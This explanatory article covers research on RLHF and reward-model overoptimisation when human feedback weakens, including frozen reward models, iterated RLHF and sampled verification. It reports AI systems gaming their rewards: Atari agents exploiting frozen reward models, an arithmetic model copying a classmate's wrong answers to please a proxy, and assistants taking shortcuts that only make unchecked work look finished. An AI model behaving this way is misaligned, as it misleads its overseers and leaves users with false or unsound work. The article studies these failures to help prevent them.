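# What happens to an optimised AI system when human feedback is weakened

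## How feedback holds an optimising system to its purpose

Developers build many AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, by optimisation. They choose a score to stand for good performance and run a procedure that adjusts the system until the score is high. The score rarely matches exactly what they want, so people look at what the system produces and correct the score where it is wrong. Human judgments used to set or correct the score are called human feedback. What a system learns when this feedback weakens depends on what the feedback contributed before.

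### Policy, reward and proxy

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by making highly rewarded outputs more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The system being trained is called the policy. It takes an input and assigns a probability to each possible output or action. The reward is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both terms with a thermostat that learns by trial and error. The input is the room temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 while the room stays within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random. Over many trials, the switching that earned reward becomes more frequent, until the policy settles on a rule like "on below 70, off above".

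A thermostat's reward nearly matches its aim, but nobody can write a comparable formula for a helpful answer or a fair summary. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), therefore distinguishes the true objective, which is what the developers want from an output, from the proxy, which is the score used in training. The two need not agree in value, but they should rank outputs in the same order, and trouble starts where they do not. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Because the true objective cannot be measured directly, experimenters represent it with a measure, often called the gold score, that they trust more than the proxy.

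### How RLHF works, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds the proxy from people's judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues considered tasks such as scrambling an egg, where a person can easily recognise success but cannot express it as a function of a robot's sensors. Scoring every attempt would take far too much of people's time, because RL needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. So they trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two short video clips a person would prefer, and used its predictions to supply the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

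In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. The training recipe, which ChatGPT later followed closely, has three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts, which gave the starting model.
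2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then fitted a reward model that gives each answer a number, such that the difference between two numbers predicts how often a person prefers one answer to the other. A difference of 0 means even odds; a difference of 2 means about 88%.
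3. The policy answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an RL algorithm shifted the policy towards the higher scores. This last set carried no human labels at all.

The third step pursues the following goal:

maximise E[proxy reward] − β · KL(policy, starting model)

E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's answers to them. The proxy reward is the reward model's score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the starting model's probability for it. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The developers choose β, which sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. If the policy gives an answer half the time and the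 starting model gave it one time in a hundred, the log ratio is about 3.9, and with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.39 from that answer's reward. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model to raise its score. The KL penalty contains no information about what people want, and only discourages the policy from moving far towards answers of kinds that were rare in the reward model's training data.

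The method worked well enough that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the proxy it relied on was rough. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the preferences of contractors whose judgements were not in the training data about 70% of the time.

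By 2026 RLHF had become one stage of training among several. Lambert writes that developers also train models on worked examples and with verifiable rewards, which a program computes, for instance by checking an answer against a known one. Developers seldom run RLHF just once, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes an ongoing process in which they keep revising the preference data and the reward models.

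### Feedback in the engineer's sense

That repetition brings RLHF close to feedback in the engineering sense, which means measuring a system's output and using the measurement to correct its next action. A thermostat does this with room temperature. The mathematician Norbert Wiener developed a general science of such loops, which he called cybernetics. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum traces the field to Wiener's work on anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War.

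Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that human feedback can come too late to correct a machine. Draughts programs of the day could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Machines could thus outperform people at a task that people understood only after it was over, when criticism was useless. An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to press it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles and motor nerves cannot stand up because they receive no signals about the position of their limbs. Likewise, the owner of an automatic bottle factory set to maximise output may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

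Wiener concluded that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better make sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A proxy reward is such an imitation. Wiener was thinking mainly of machines that act too fast for people to intervene, but a checker may also lack access, expertise or time. In all these cases, people have to specify the purpose more exactly at the start if they can correct less along the way.

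### Stating the goal and correcting errors

Human feedback during training shows what people want and corrects errors in situations that only the trained system reaches. Even a good set of comparisons doesn't remove the need for correction, because the people who made them were judging the outputs of an early policy. As RL changes the policy, its outputs drift away from anything a person has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

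Christiano and colleagues trained the policy while people compared fresh clips of its behaviour and the reward model was updated on their answers. They collected comparisons quickly at first and more slowly later, so that the reward model would be good from the start and still adapt as the agent met new states. When they instead gathered every comparison at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward and the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, for example, an agent avoided losing points but did not score any. The researchers concluded that feedback has to be "intertwined" with learning.

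InstructGPT is a partial counterexample. Most of its comparisons were between answers from models that had not yet been through RL, and it still improved. How much new human feedback a system needs probably depends on how far training moves it from the outputs people have judged, and the KL penalty limits that distance.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

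In RL this appears as overoptimisation, which is training past the point where the true score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy keeps improving on the proxy, which Lambert says was never quite the right metric.

### What the reward leaves open

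Overoptimisation requires a flaw in the score, but a missing check can do damage even when every score that people give is correct. Suppose an office assistant handles ten kinds of task in equal numbers. Reviewers check seven kinds and award 1 point for sound work and 0 for anything else. Nobody checks the other three, which earn 0 whatever the assistant does. For each of these three kinds, it can do the work properly or take a shortcut that only makes the work look finished. An assistant that does all the checked tasks perfectly can therefore follow any of eight policies.

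| Unchecked kinds done properly | Number of such policies | Reward per task | Share of all work that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 90% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 70% |

All eight earn the same reward, so the reward does not determine which one training produces. This remains true with longer training on the seven checked kinds, more careful reviewers or larger rewards for those seven.

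When two answers earn equal reward, the starting model may determine how often the trained model gives each one. In the exact solution to the RLHF formula, the best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal reward therefore keep the ratio they had before training. If the starting model took the shortcut on an unchecked task four times out of five, the ideal trained policy does too.

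Real networks depart from this ideal because they use the same parameters for every task, so training on the checked kinds also changes behaviour on the rest. The direction of the change depends on the learning method, what is easiest to learn, and chance. Wang and colleagues argue that optimisation drifts towards shortcuts because they achieve high reward with less computation. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents trained from different random seeds can match each other in testing and still behave differently in situations unlike those in training. The effect can also be benign. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although such requests were very rare in its training data. So a network may well do an unchecked task correctly, but the reward is not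 what makes it do so.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same problem at the level of goals, where several reward functions can fit everything in training but diverge outside it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this problem. In its example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns almost as much as "go to the cheese". Let α be the share of training situations in which the two goals reward different behaviour, and let ε be the margin by which training may fall short of the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal throughout. Rare checks create the same problem for the office assistant. If reviewers look at one of the neglected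 kinds of task once in a hundred times, a shortcut there lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 points per task, and training that stops within 0.001 of the best score may leave the shortcut in place.

The theorem shows that such a policy can survive training, but not how often one does. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary keep selecting the situations in which the policy falls furthest short. In their experiments, this made misgeneralisation less common but did not always prevent it. The method also depends on a correct reward in the situations the adversary selects, and where only people can provide that reward, someone still has to check what the policy does.

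*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Rui Wang, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, no amount of proxy data can replace verification, which means finding out whether an output really achieves the aim. The proof uses two worlds in which every signal available without verification looks the same, but whatever succeeds in one fails in the other. With success scored from 0 to 1, any policy's scores in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so it scores half or less in at least one of them. Without verification, a learner cannot tell which world it is in. If the best achievable score is V in both, then in at least one world the learner falls short by V − ½ or more, with a probability of at least one half, however much proxy data it has gathered. The proof covers only cases where such a pair of worlds is possible. Verification adds nothing where the proxy data already settles the outcome,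 and this exception matters for mathematics and games, where exact rules can decide who is right.

### Ways in which feedback weakens

Feedback can lose its hold on a system well before anyone removes it, and in several different ways.

- People stop updating it. The reward model stays as it was while the policy goes on changing, so nobody corrects the errors that appear later.
- People check only a sample of the outputs and leave the rest to the proxy.
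- Another signal outweighs it. Careful judgments still enter the reward, but something easier to raise, such as user approval, counts for more.
- The people who judge cannot see enough. They lack the time, the knowledge or the view of the work to tell a sound output from a plausible one. The policy can then gain reward through sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.
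- People judge only some kinds of task, as in the office example.
- People judge only part of each output, for instance a final answer without the reasoning that led to it.
- A program takes over from people. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, describe the simplest version, a function that returns 1 if an answer equals the known answer and 0 if it does not; for code, unit tests can play that part.
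- Developers take people out of the training loop altogether, and the reward comes from the system's own judgment or from an exact rule.

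## Reward models that are no longer updated

In the simplest case of weakened feedback, the feedback stops. Developers collect one batch of human comparisons, fit a reward model to it and train a policy against that model without updating it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing RLHF implementations as offline in this sense. Developers who repeat the cycle still hold the reward model fixed within each round, so the policy still trains without new feedback, though for shorter stretches.

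### Early tests in games

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on comparisons gathered only at the start of training and others on comparisons gathered throughout. They used the same number in both cases, 700 for each simulated robot task and, with minor exceptions, 5,500 for each Atari game. A program answered the comparisons from the task's true score, so human error did not affect the result. The Pong agent trained only on early comparisons avoided losing points but scored none, and it sometimes played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events endlessly.

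The researchers attributed this to changes in the situations an agent visits as it learns. An untrained Pong agent misses most balls and seldom wins a point. A reward model can learn from clips of its play that missing the ball is bad, but the clips contain little evidence that winning a point is good. Once the agent has learned to return every ball, it reaches situations that the early clips hardly covered, and the reward model gives it no incentive to score.

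In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them spread over the run. They then froze the final reward model from the most successful run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This reward model had been trained on feedback about both skilled and beginners' play. Even so, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that received continuing feedback, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the agent found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward rose steeply while its true score plummeted.

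Agents with continuing feedback sometimes exploited the reward model too, especially when the labels contained errors, but their scores dropped only temporarily. An annotator could mark an exploit down as soon as it became common in the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen, probably because the comparisons had closed the loopholes the first agent found, while a new agent learned along a different path and found others.

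### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true score changes throughout optimisation. The study used GPT-3 models, which are several generations old, but later studies still build on its method and formulas.

Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They called the large model's score the gold score and a small model's score the proxy.

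They optimised the proxy with RL and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone, but a larger n moves the chosen answers further from what the starting model typically writes. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

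best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α governs the early rise and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose on data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

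The fitted constants differ between proxies. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve is as follows.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

This curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where the gold score is α²/4β = 1. The proxy score rises all the way down the table because larger pools of answers have higher maximum proxy scores on average. Someone who saw only the proxy score would choose n = 60,000 and lose a third of the possible gain in gold score.

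The RL curve peaks at a distance of d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.5, with a gold score of 0.9. In the RL experiments, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Small reductions in β have a large effect on the peak because β is inside an exponential. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises its gold score to 1.5.

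More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the constants did not follow a clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

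Gao and colleagues connect α and β with different faults in the proxy. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent random error, and the gold score and the error follow bell curves with the same variance, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy for as long as the proxy rises. Random error can therefore make the climb less steep, which lowers α, but it cannot produce a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the later fall, and so β, mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

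The KL penalty did not fix this problem. Policies trained with a penalty had the same gold score at a given KL divergence as policies trained without one, but stopped earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

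### What a fixed set of comparisons can support

How far a policy can usefully move from its starting model depends on how much feedback the reward model has had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out this relation for a set of comparisons chosen in advance. They treat the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

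gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are suitable for a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and a policy has no information about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The KL limit caps the gain separately, because a policy that stays close to its starting model cannot concentrate on the few best answers.

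If p is 1, the comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ for M = 600 and 5.2σ for M = 300,000, so 500 times as much feedback raises the limit by about 37%. With 300,000 comparisons, optimising a policy beyond a KL divergence of about 13 yields no further gain from the feedback and risks optimising the proxy's errors.

Real answers resemble one another, so a reward model can generalise in ways that would be impossible if the draws were independent. To test whether the relation still holds, the researchers trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the verdicts of a 70-billion-parameter judge and used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score grew in line with √log M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no random errors. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M fitted far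 worse. The researchers tested only selection among answers written by the starting model, and left training policies to future work.

### Fresh labels over several rounds

Enlarging the original set of comparisons thus brings slow returns. Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the outputs of the current policy, retrain the reward model and optimise again, which is called iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the gold score becomes

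R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then adds the same gain as the first, so after k rounds both the peak gold score and its distance from the start are k times as large. In the RL example above, four rounds would raise the best gold score from 0.9 to 3.6. Fresh labels offset only the loss that β describes. The proxy's random error, which lowers α, still reduces the gold score as much as before.

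Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four actual rounds and found smaller gains. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the human judges, comparing the latest policy's answers on 1,000 instructions in each round. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

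In the first round, gold scores collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below zero. By the fourth round they stayed positive at that distance, if every round restarted from the original model. This held even when the reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons and so had no more data than in the first round. Some of the benefit must therefore come from which outputs the judges see, not just how many.

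The amount of data also mattered. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest batch or a fixed-size sample from every batch. Averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from successive rounds was not clearly better than using the latest model. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, combining their scores worked almost as well as pooling the data.

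The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four under every design. This gives little support to the idea that each new round helps as much as the first. It does not directly test Gao and colleagues' estimate, because the most reliable design returned to the original model each round, so the distances did not add up.

### Refreshing a weak grader on open-ended tasks

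Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied the same problem on larger models and on tasks without a checkable answer. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment. For the proxy, they prompted the same model as the policy to act as a grader. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert on the stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on the plans. These stronger models wrote a critique of each output and scored it out of 100.

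To find out how much improvement was possible, they first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured every method that needed fewer graded outputs by the share of this gain it recovered.

Training on the weak proxy alone recovered 8% of the gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). These figures overstate how well the unrefreshed proxy would work without expert checks, because the expert graded samples every 50 to 100 training steps and the researchers kept the last version of the policy before its expert score began to fall. Overoptimisation began within a few hundred steps, at a point that varied from run to run, so a developer without those checks would not have known when to stop.

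The most successful remedy was to fine-tune the proxy repeatedly, in three steps.

1. The expert grades outputs of the starting policy, and the proxy learns to reproduce its critiques and scores.
2. The policy trains against the proxy for a fixed period, between 250 and 800 steps depending on the experiment.
3. The expert grades outputs of the current policy, the proxy learns from these as well, and the policy continues training.

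| Source of the reward | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proxy, never refreshed | 8% of the gain | 39% |
| Proxy refreshed with new grading instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy refreshed by fine-tuning | 100%, with 3 times fewer; about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

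Full recovery on stories took 20,000 graded outputs at the start and another 10,000 every 800 steps. For plans, 3,000 at the start and 1,500 every 250 steps were enough. This is far less work than grading every output, but still a lot for a human expert who has to write a critique of each one.

Rewriting the proxy's grading instructions took far fewer resources but was much less effective. The strong model wrote a grading guide from ten graded examples, and the researchers replaced the guide when the policy began to overoptimise. Almost all the benefit had appeared by the first replacement. The method did no better than the original prompt on plans. Fresh feedback evidently has to change the grader's judgment thoroughly enough to withstand further optimisation.

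The fine-tuned proxies were trained on more expert feedback, and on fresher feedback, and a further experiment on stories helps to separate the two effects. Ye and Benton froze the proxies from successive rounds and used them to train new policies from scratch. Near the starting policy, all of these proxies agreed with the expert about equally well, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed with it more. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the one from the first round, trained only on the starting policy's outputs, did not. The later proxies had also been trained on more examples in total, so the experiment does not fully separate freshness from amount, but its result fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that a new batch helps even when the amount of data stays the same.

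The experiment also shows that a frozen reward model can work well if the feedback it was trained on covers the kinds of output that optimisation will produce. In the three Atari games, by contrast, new agents exploited a frozen model from a successful run. The policies that Ye and Benton trained from scratch started from the same language model as the earlier ones and may have drifted in similar directions, whereas a game-playing agent can find a very different strategy by chance.

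### Why written feedback helped

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores without the critiques, using as much data as in the most expensive story experiment. Policies overoptimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each refresh restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, which then declined sharply again. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores performed as well as one trained on both.

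A proxy trained only on scores has to infer what makes a story good. If the better stories also happen to be longer or to use more unusual words, a proxy that rewards those features fits the scores almost as well as one that rewards coherent plots. RL then produces stories that have those features but lack coherent plots. A critique that names a contradiction in the plot identifies a specific fault, which the proxy can then check for in stories unlike any the expert has graded.

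Part of the advantage may come from reasoning while grading. The proxies that learned from critiques wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the score-only proxy gave its score directly. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the expert's comments.

### Damage that later feedback does not undo

Updating the reward model works best before the policy's true ("gold") score has fallen far. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that continued from the previous round instead of restarting could not recover after overoptimising again in the second round. Their average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. Starting each round from a blend of the old and new parameters gave steadier progress, but the worst runs still did not recover.

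One cause is that prolonged optimisation makes a policy's outputs less varied. RL can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes gives, so if good answers have become very rare, even a corrected reward has little to reinforce. Ye and Benton found a related problem with rewritten grading instructions. In later rounds, the policy's outputs already earned close to the maximum proxy score, and new instructions generally failed to restore the proxy's initial agreement with the expert.

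They therefore checked for the decline directly in these runs by having the expert grade 100 outputs after every 50 training steps. Warning signs that took less effort to measure were less reliable. Some estimates relied on the theory that training on a proxy should raise the expert's score as long as the two are positively correlated on the policy's current outputs. These estimates mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that incoherence, invented facts or excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly, which an estimate based on small, gradual changes misses.

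Restarting from the original model avoids the damage but discards whatever the policy has learned. Wolf and colleagues still recommend it as the most robust choice, while noting that it limits how far optimisation can go.

### Corrections without new human labels

Some methods try to keep a reward model accurate without collecting more human judgments. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model on the old comparisons as the policy changes, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to give. On summarisation and chatbot data, this performed significantly better than standard RLHF. The approach depends on the old data containing some answers like the new ones, because reweighting adds no new judgments.

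*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties during training. A separate language model periodically examines the policy's outputs and their scores, identifies bad behaviour that seems to earn reward, and writes a penalty for it. Another model judges each new output and applies the penalties. The penalties stopped the decline in performance and allowed longer training with better results. When the researchers instead retrained the reward model on the bad behaviour they had found, reward hacking continued, so refreshing a reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Some overoptimisation also remained after Wolf and colleagues' four rounds.

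### Judges that were themselves models

The 2025 and 2026 experiments that measured the value of more or fresher feedback used AI models as judges instead of people. Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Aouad and colleagues used one with 70 billion parameters, and Ye and Benton used two versions of Claude Opus. The studies are therefore good evidence about what happens when a weaker grader replaces a stronger one, but it is uncertain how well the numbers apply to human judges.

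Random disagreement in the labels is probably a smaller problem than consistent human error. Aouad and colleagues repeated their test with about a third of the labels differing from the judge's noiseless verdicts, and the gold score still grew in much the same way, though the fit was slightly looser. Consistent errors are harder to simulate. People may prefer an answer that flatters them or only appears to do what they want, and a reward model that learns this preference perfectly will still train the policy to give such answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up left out this gap between the labels and what people intend. They also warned that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may agree with a model judge more closely than it would with a person.

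A strong model judge is also an imperfect gold standard. When Ye and Benton trained policies on the expert's own scores for too long, the outputs lost their variety, and they had to cut the runs short by hand. Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators for some of their Atari runs, and found that agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong with human feedback than with a program answering from the true score. The annotators had tried to encourage promising moves along the way, and the reward models trained on their feedback no longer matched the aim of the game.

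## Checking only a small share of the answers

An alternative to refreshing the reward model is to leave the proxy unchanged, check a random sample of the policy's answers during training, and use the results in the reward. Rui Wang varied the sample size in an arithmetic task and found that checking 5% of answers was either ample or useless, depending on how the checks entered the reward.

### Arithmetic with an unreliable classmate

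The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with half a billion parameters. It had to work out whole-number expressions with one to three operations. Each prompt also mentioned a classmate's answer, which was right 30% of the time and otherwise off by between 1 and 10. A program with access to the true answer stood in for the costly human check.

The proxy was the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first was a small classifier's estimate of whether the answer was right. Wang built the classifier from 4,096 checked answers that the model gave before RL. Given a right and a wrong answer from the pre-RL model, it scored the right one higher about 89% of the time. The second number was 1 if the answer matched the classmate's and 0 otherwise. Wang added this bonus to reward a crude form of sycophancy. A model that always copies the classmate gets at least 0.5 from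 the proxy and is right 30% of the time.

Wang trained the model 39 times, on 25,600 answers per run, with three random seeds for each setting. All runs included a KL penalty.

| Reward | Answers checked during training | Final accuracy | Answers matching the classmate's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 | 31.8% | 99.7% |
| Proxy only, KL penalty ten times as large | 0 | 79.8% | 42.2% |
| Checks mixed in without correction, 5% | about 1,240 | 32.0% | 99.3% |
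| Checks mixed in without correction, 20% | about 5,150 | 44.8% | 85.3% |
| Checks properly weighted, 5% | about 1,300 | 96.5–98.2% | 31–32% |
| Checks properly weighted, 20% | about 5,150 | 96.9–98.6% | 32% |
| Every answer checked | 25,600 | 98.2% | 31.5% |

A model that solves every problem still matches the classmate 30% of the time, so the last three rows show almost no copying. With the proxy alone, accuracy fell from a peak of 81.8% to 31.8%. In two of the three runs, the most accurate saved version was the model before any training. The larger KL penalty slowed the decline but did not stop it.

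Both the classifier and the bonus failed. The final proxy-trained model had an average proxy score of 0.959 and earned nearly the whole bonus, so the classifier must have rated its answers at about 0.92 on average, although fewer than a third were right. Like the frozen reward models of the previous section, the classifier had learned only from the starting model's answers.

### Why the weighting decides

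Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let Ỹ be the proxy score, and let ρ be the share of answers checked. The uncorrected mixture uses Y for checked answers and Ỹ for the rest, so on average an answer earns

ρY + (1 − ρ)Ỹ

Always copying has a true score of 0.3 and a proxy score of 0.959. Always solving has a true score of about 1 but a proxy score of at most 0.65, with 0.5 from the classifier and 0.15 from suggestions that happen to be right. With 5% of answers checked, copying scores 0.93 and solving at most 0.67. With 20% checked, copying scores 0.83 and solving at most 0.72. Copying scores higher until about 31% of answers are checked (ρ = 0.309/1.009). This threshold is calculated from Wang's figures; Wang does not report it. The calculation ignores the KL penalty, which would lower the threshold somewhat because the starting model mostly solved the problems.

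The weighted reward is instead

Ỹ + V(Y − Ỹ)/ρ

where V is 1 if the answer is checked and 0 if it isn't. Every answer first receives its proxy score. A check then corrects that score by the proxy's error divided by ρ. With ρ at 0.05, each check counts twenty times, to make up for the nineteen similar answers that nobody looked at.

When the classmate gets a problem wrong, the proxy might give the copied answer 0.96 and the right answer 0.45.

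| | Wrong copied answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if unchecked (95% of the time) | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Weighted reward if checked (5%) | 0.96 − 0.96/0.05 = −18.24 | 0.45 + 0.55/0.05 = 11.45 |
| Average weighted reward | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward in the uncorrected mixture | 0.91 | 0.48 |

For the copied answer, 0.95 × 0.96 and 0.05 × (−18.24) cancel exactly. The proxy drops out of the average at any ρ above zero, however bad it is. This is because V equals 1 a share ρ of the time, so the average is Ỹ + (Y − Ỹ), which is Y.

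The weighted reward is noisy. For a given answer, its variance is (1/ρ − 1)(Y − Ỹ)². The copied answer's reward averages 0 but has a standard deviation of about 4.2. Training can average out much of this noise because each of the 200 updates in a run uses 128 answers. A more accurate proxy also reduces the noise, and Wang compared four weighted rewards whose proxies differ in accuracy.

| Weighted reward, 5% of answers checked | Final accuracy | Average accuracy over the run |
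|---|---|---|
| No proxy: a checked right answer earns 20, everything else 0 | 97.5% | 90.1% |
| Proxy with correction, as above | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| The same, with more checks where the proxy had proved unreliable | 98.2% | 94.2% |
| The same, with the proxy also recalibrated on earlier checks | 98.1% | 94.9% |
| For comparison: every answer checked | 98.2% | 96.7% |

The final accuracies are too close to rank with three runs each. The differences in speed are clearer, since every run with the recalibrated proxy had a higher average accuracy than every run without a proxy. A flawed proxy can therefore speed up learning, as long as the checks determine the final result.

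A few checks also help developers decide which version of a model to keep. Wang saved nine versions from each run and tried to pick the most accurate. Choosing by proxy score gave versions on average 12.9 percentage points less accurate than the best. Spreading 64 checks evenly over the nine versions and combining them with the proxy scores by the same weighted method reduced the gap to 2.8 points, and 1,024 checks reduced it to 0.8. Concentrating the checks on the leading versions worked slightly worse, though Wang had predicted it would work better.

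### What a proxy alone cannot settle

Wang's Proposition 3, the first section's theorem about two worlds that look alike but reward opposite actions, explains why some verification is needed in this experiment. The copying bonus is the same whether the classmate is right or wrong, so it provides no evidence about whether copying is the best policy. Checking a single wrong copied answer shows that the classmate is not always right. The theorem does not cover the whole experiment, because the classifier had learned from verified answers, but those answers came from a model that had not yet been trained to copy.

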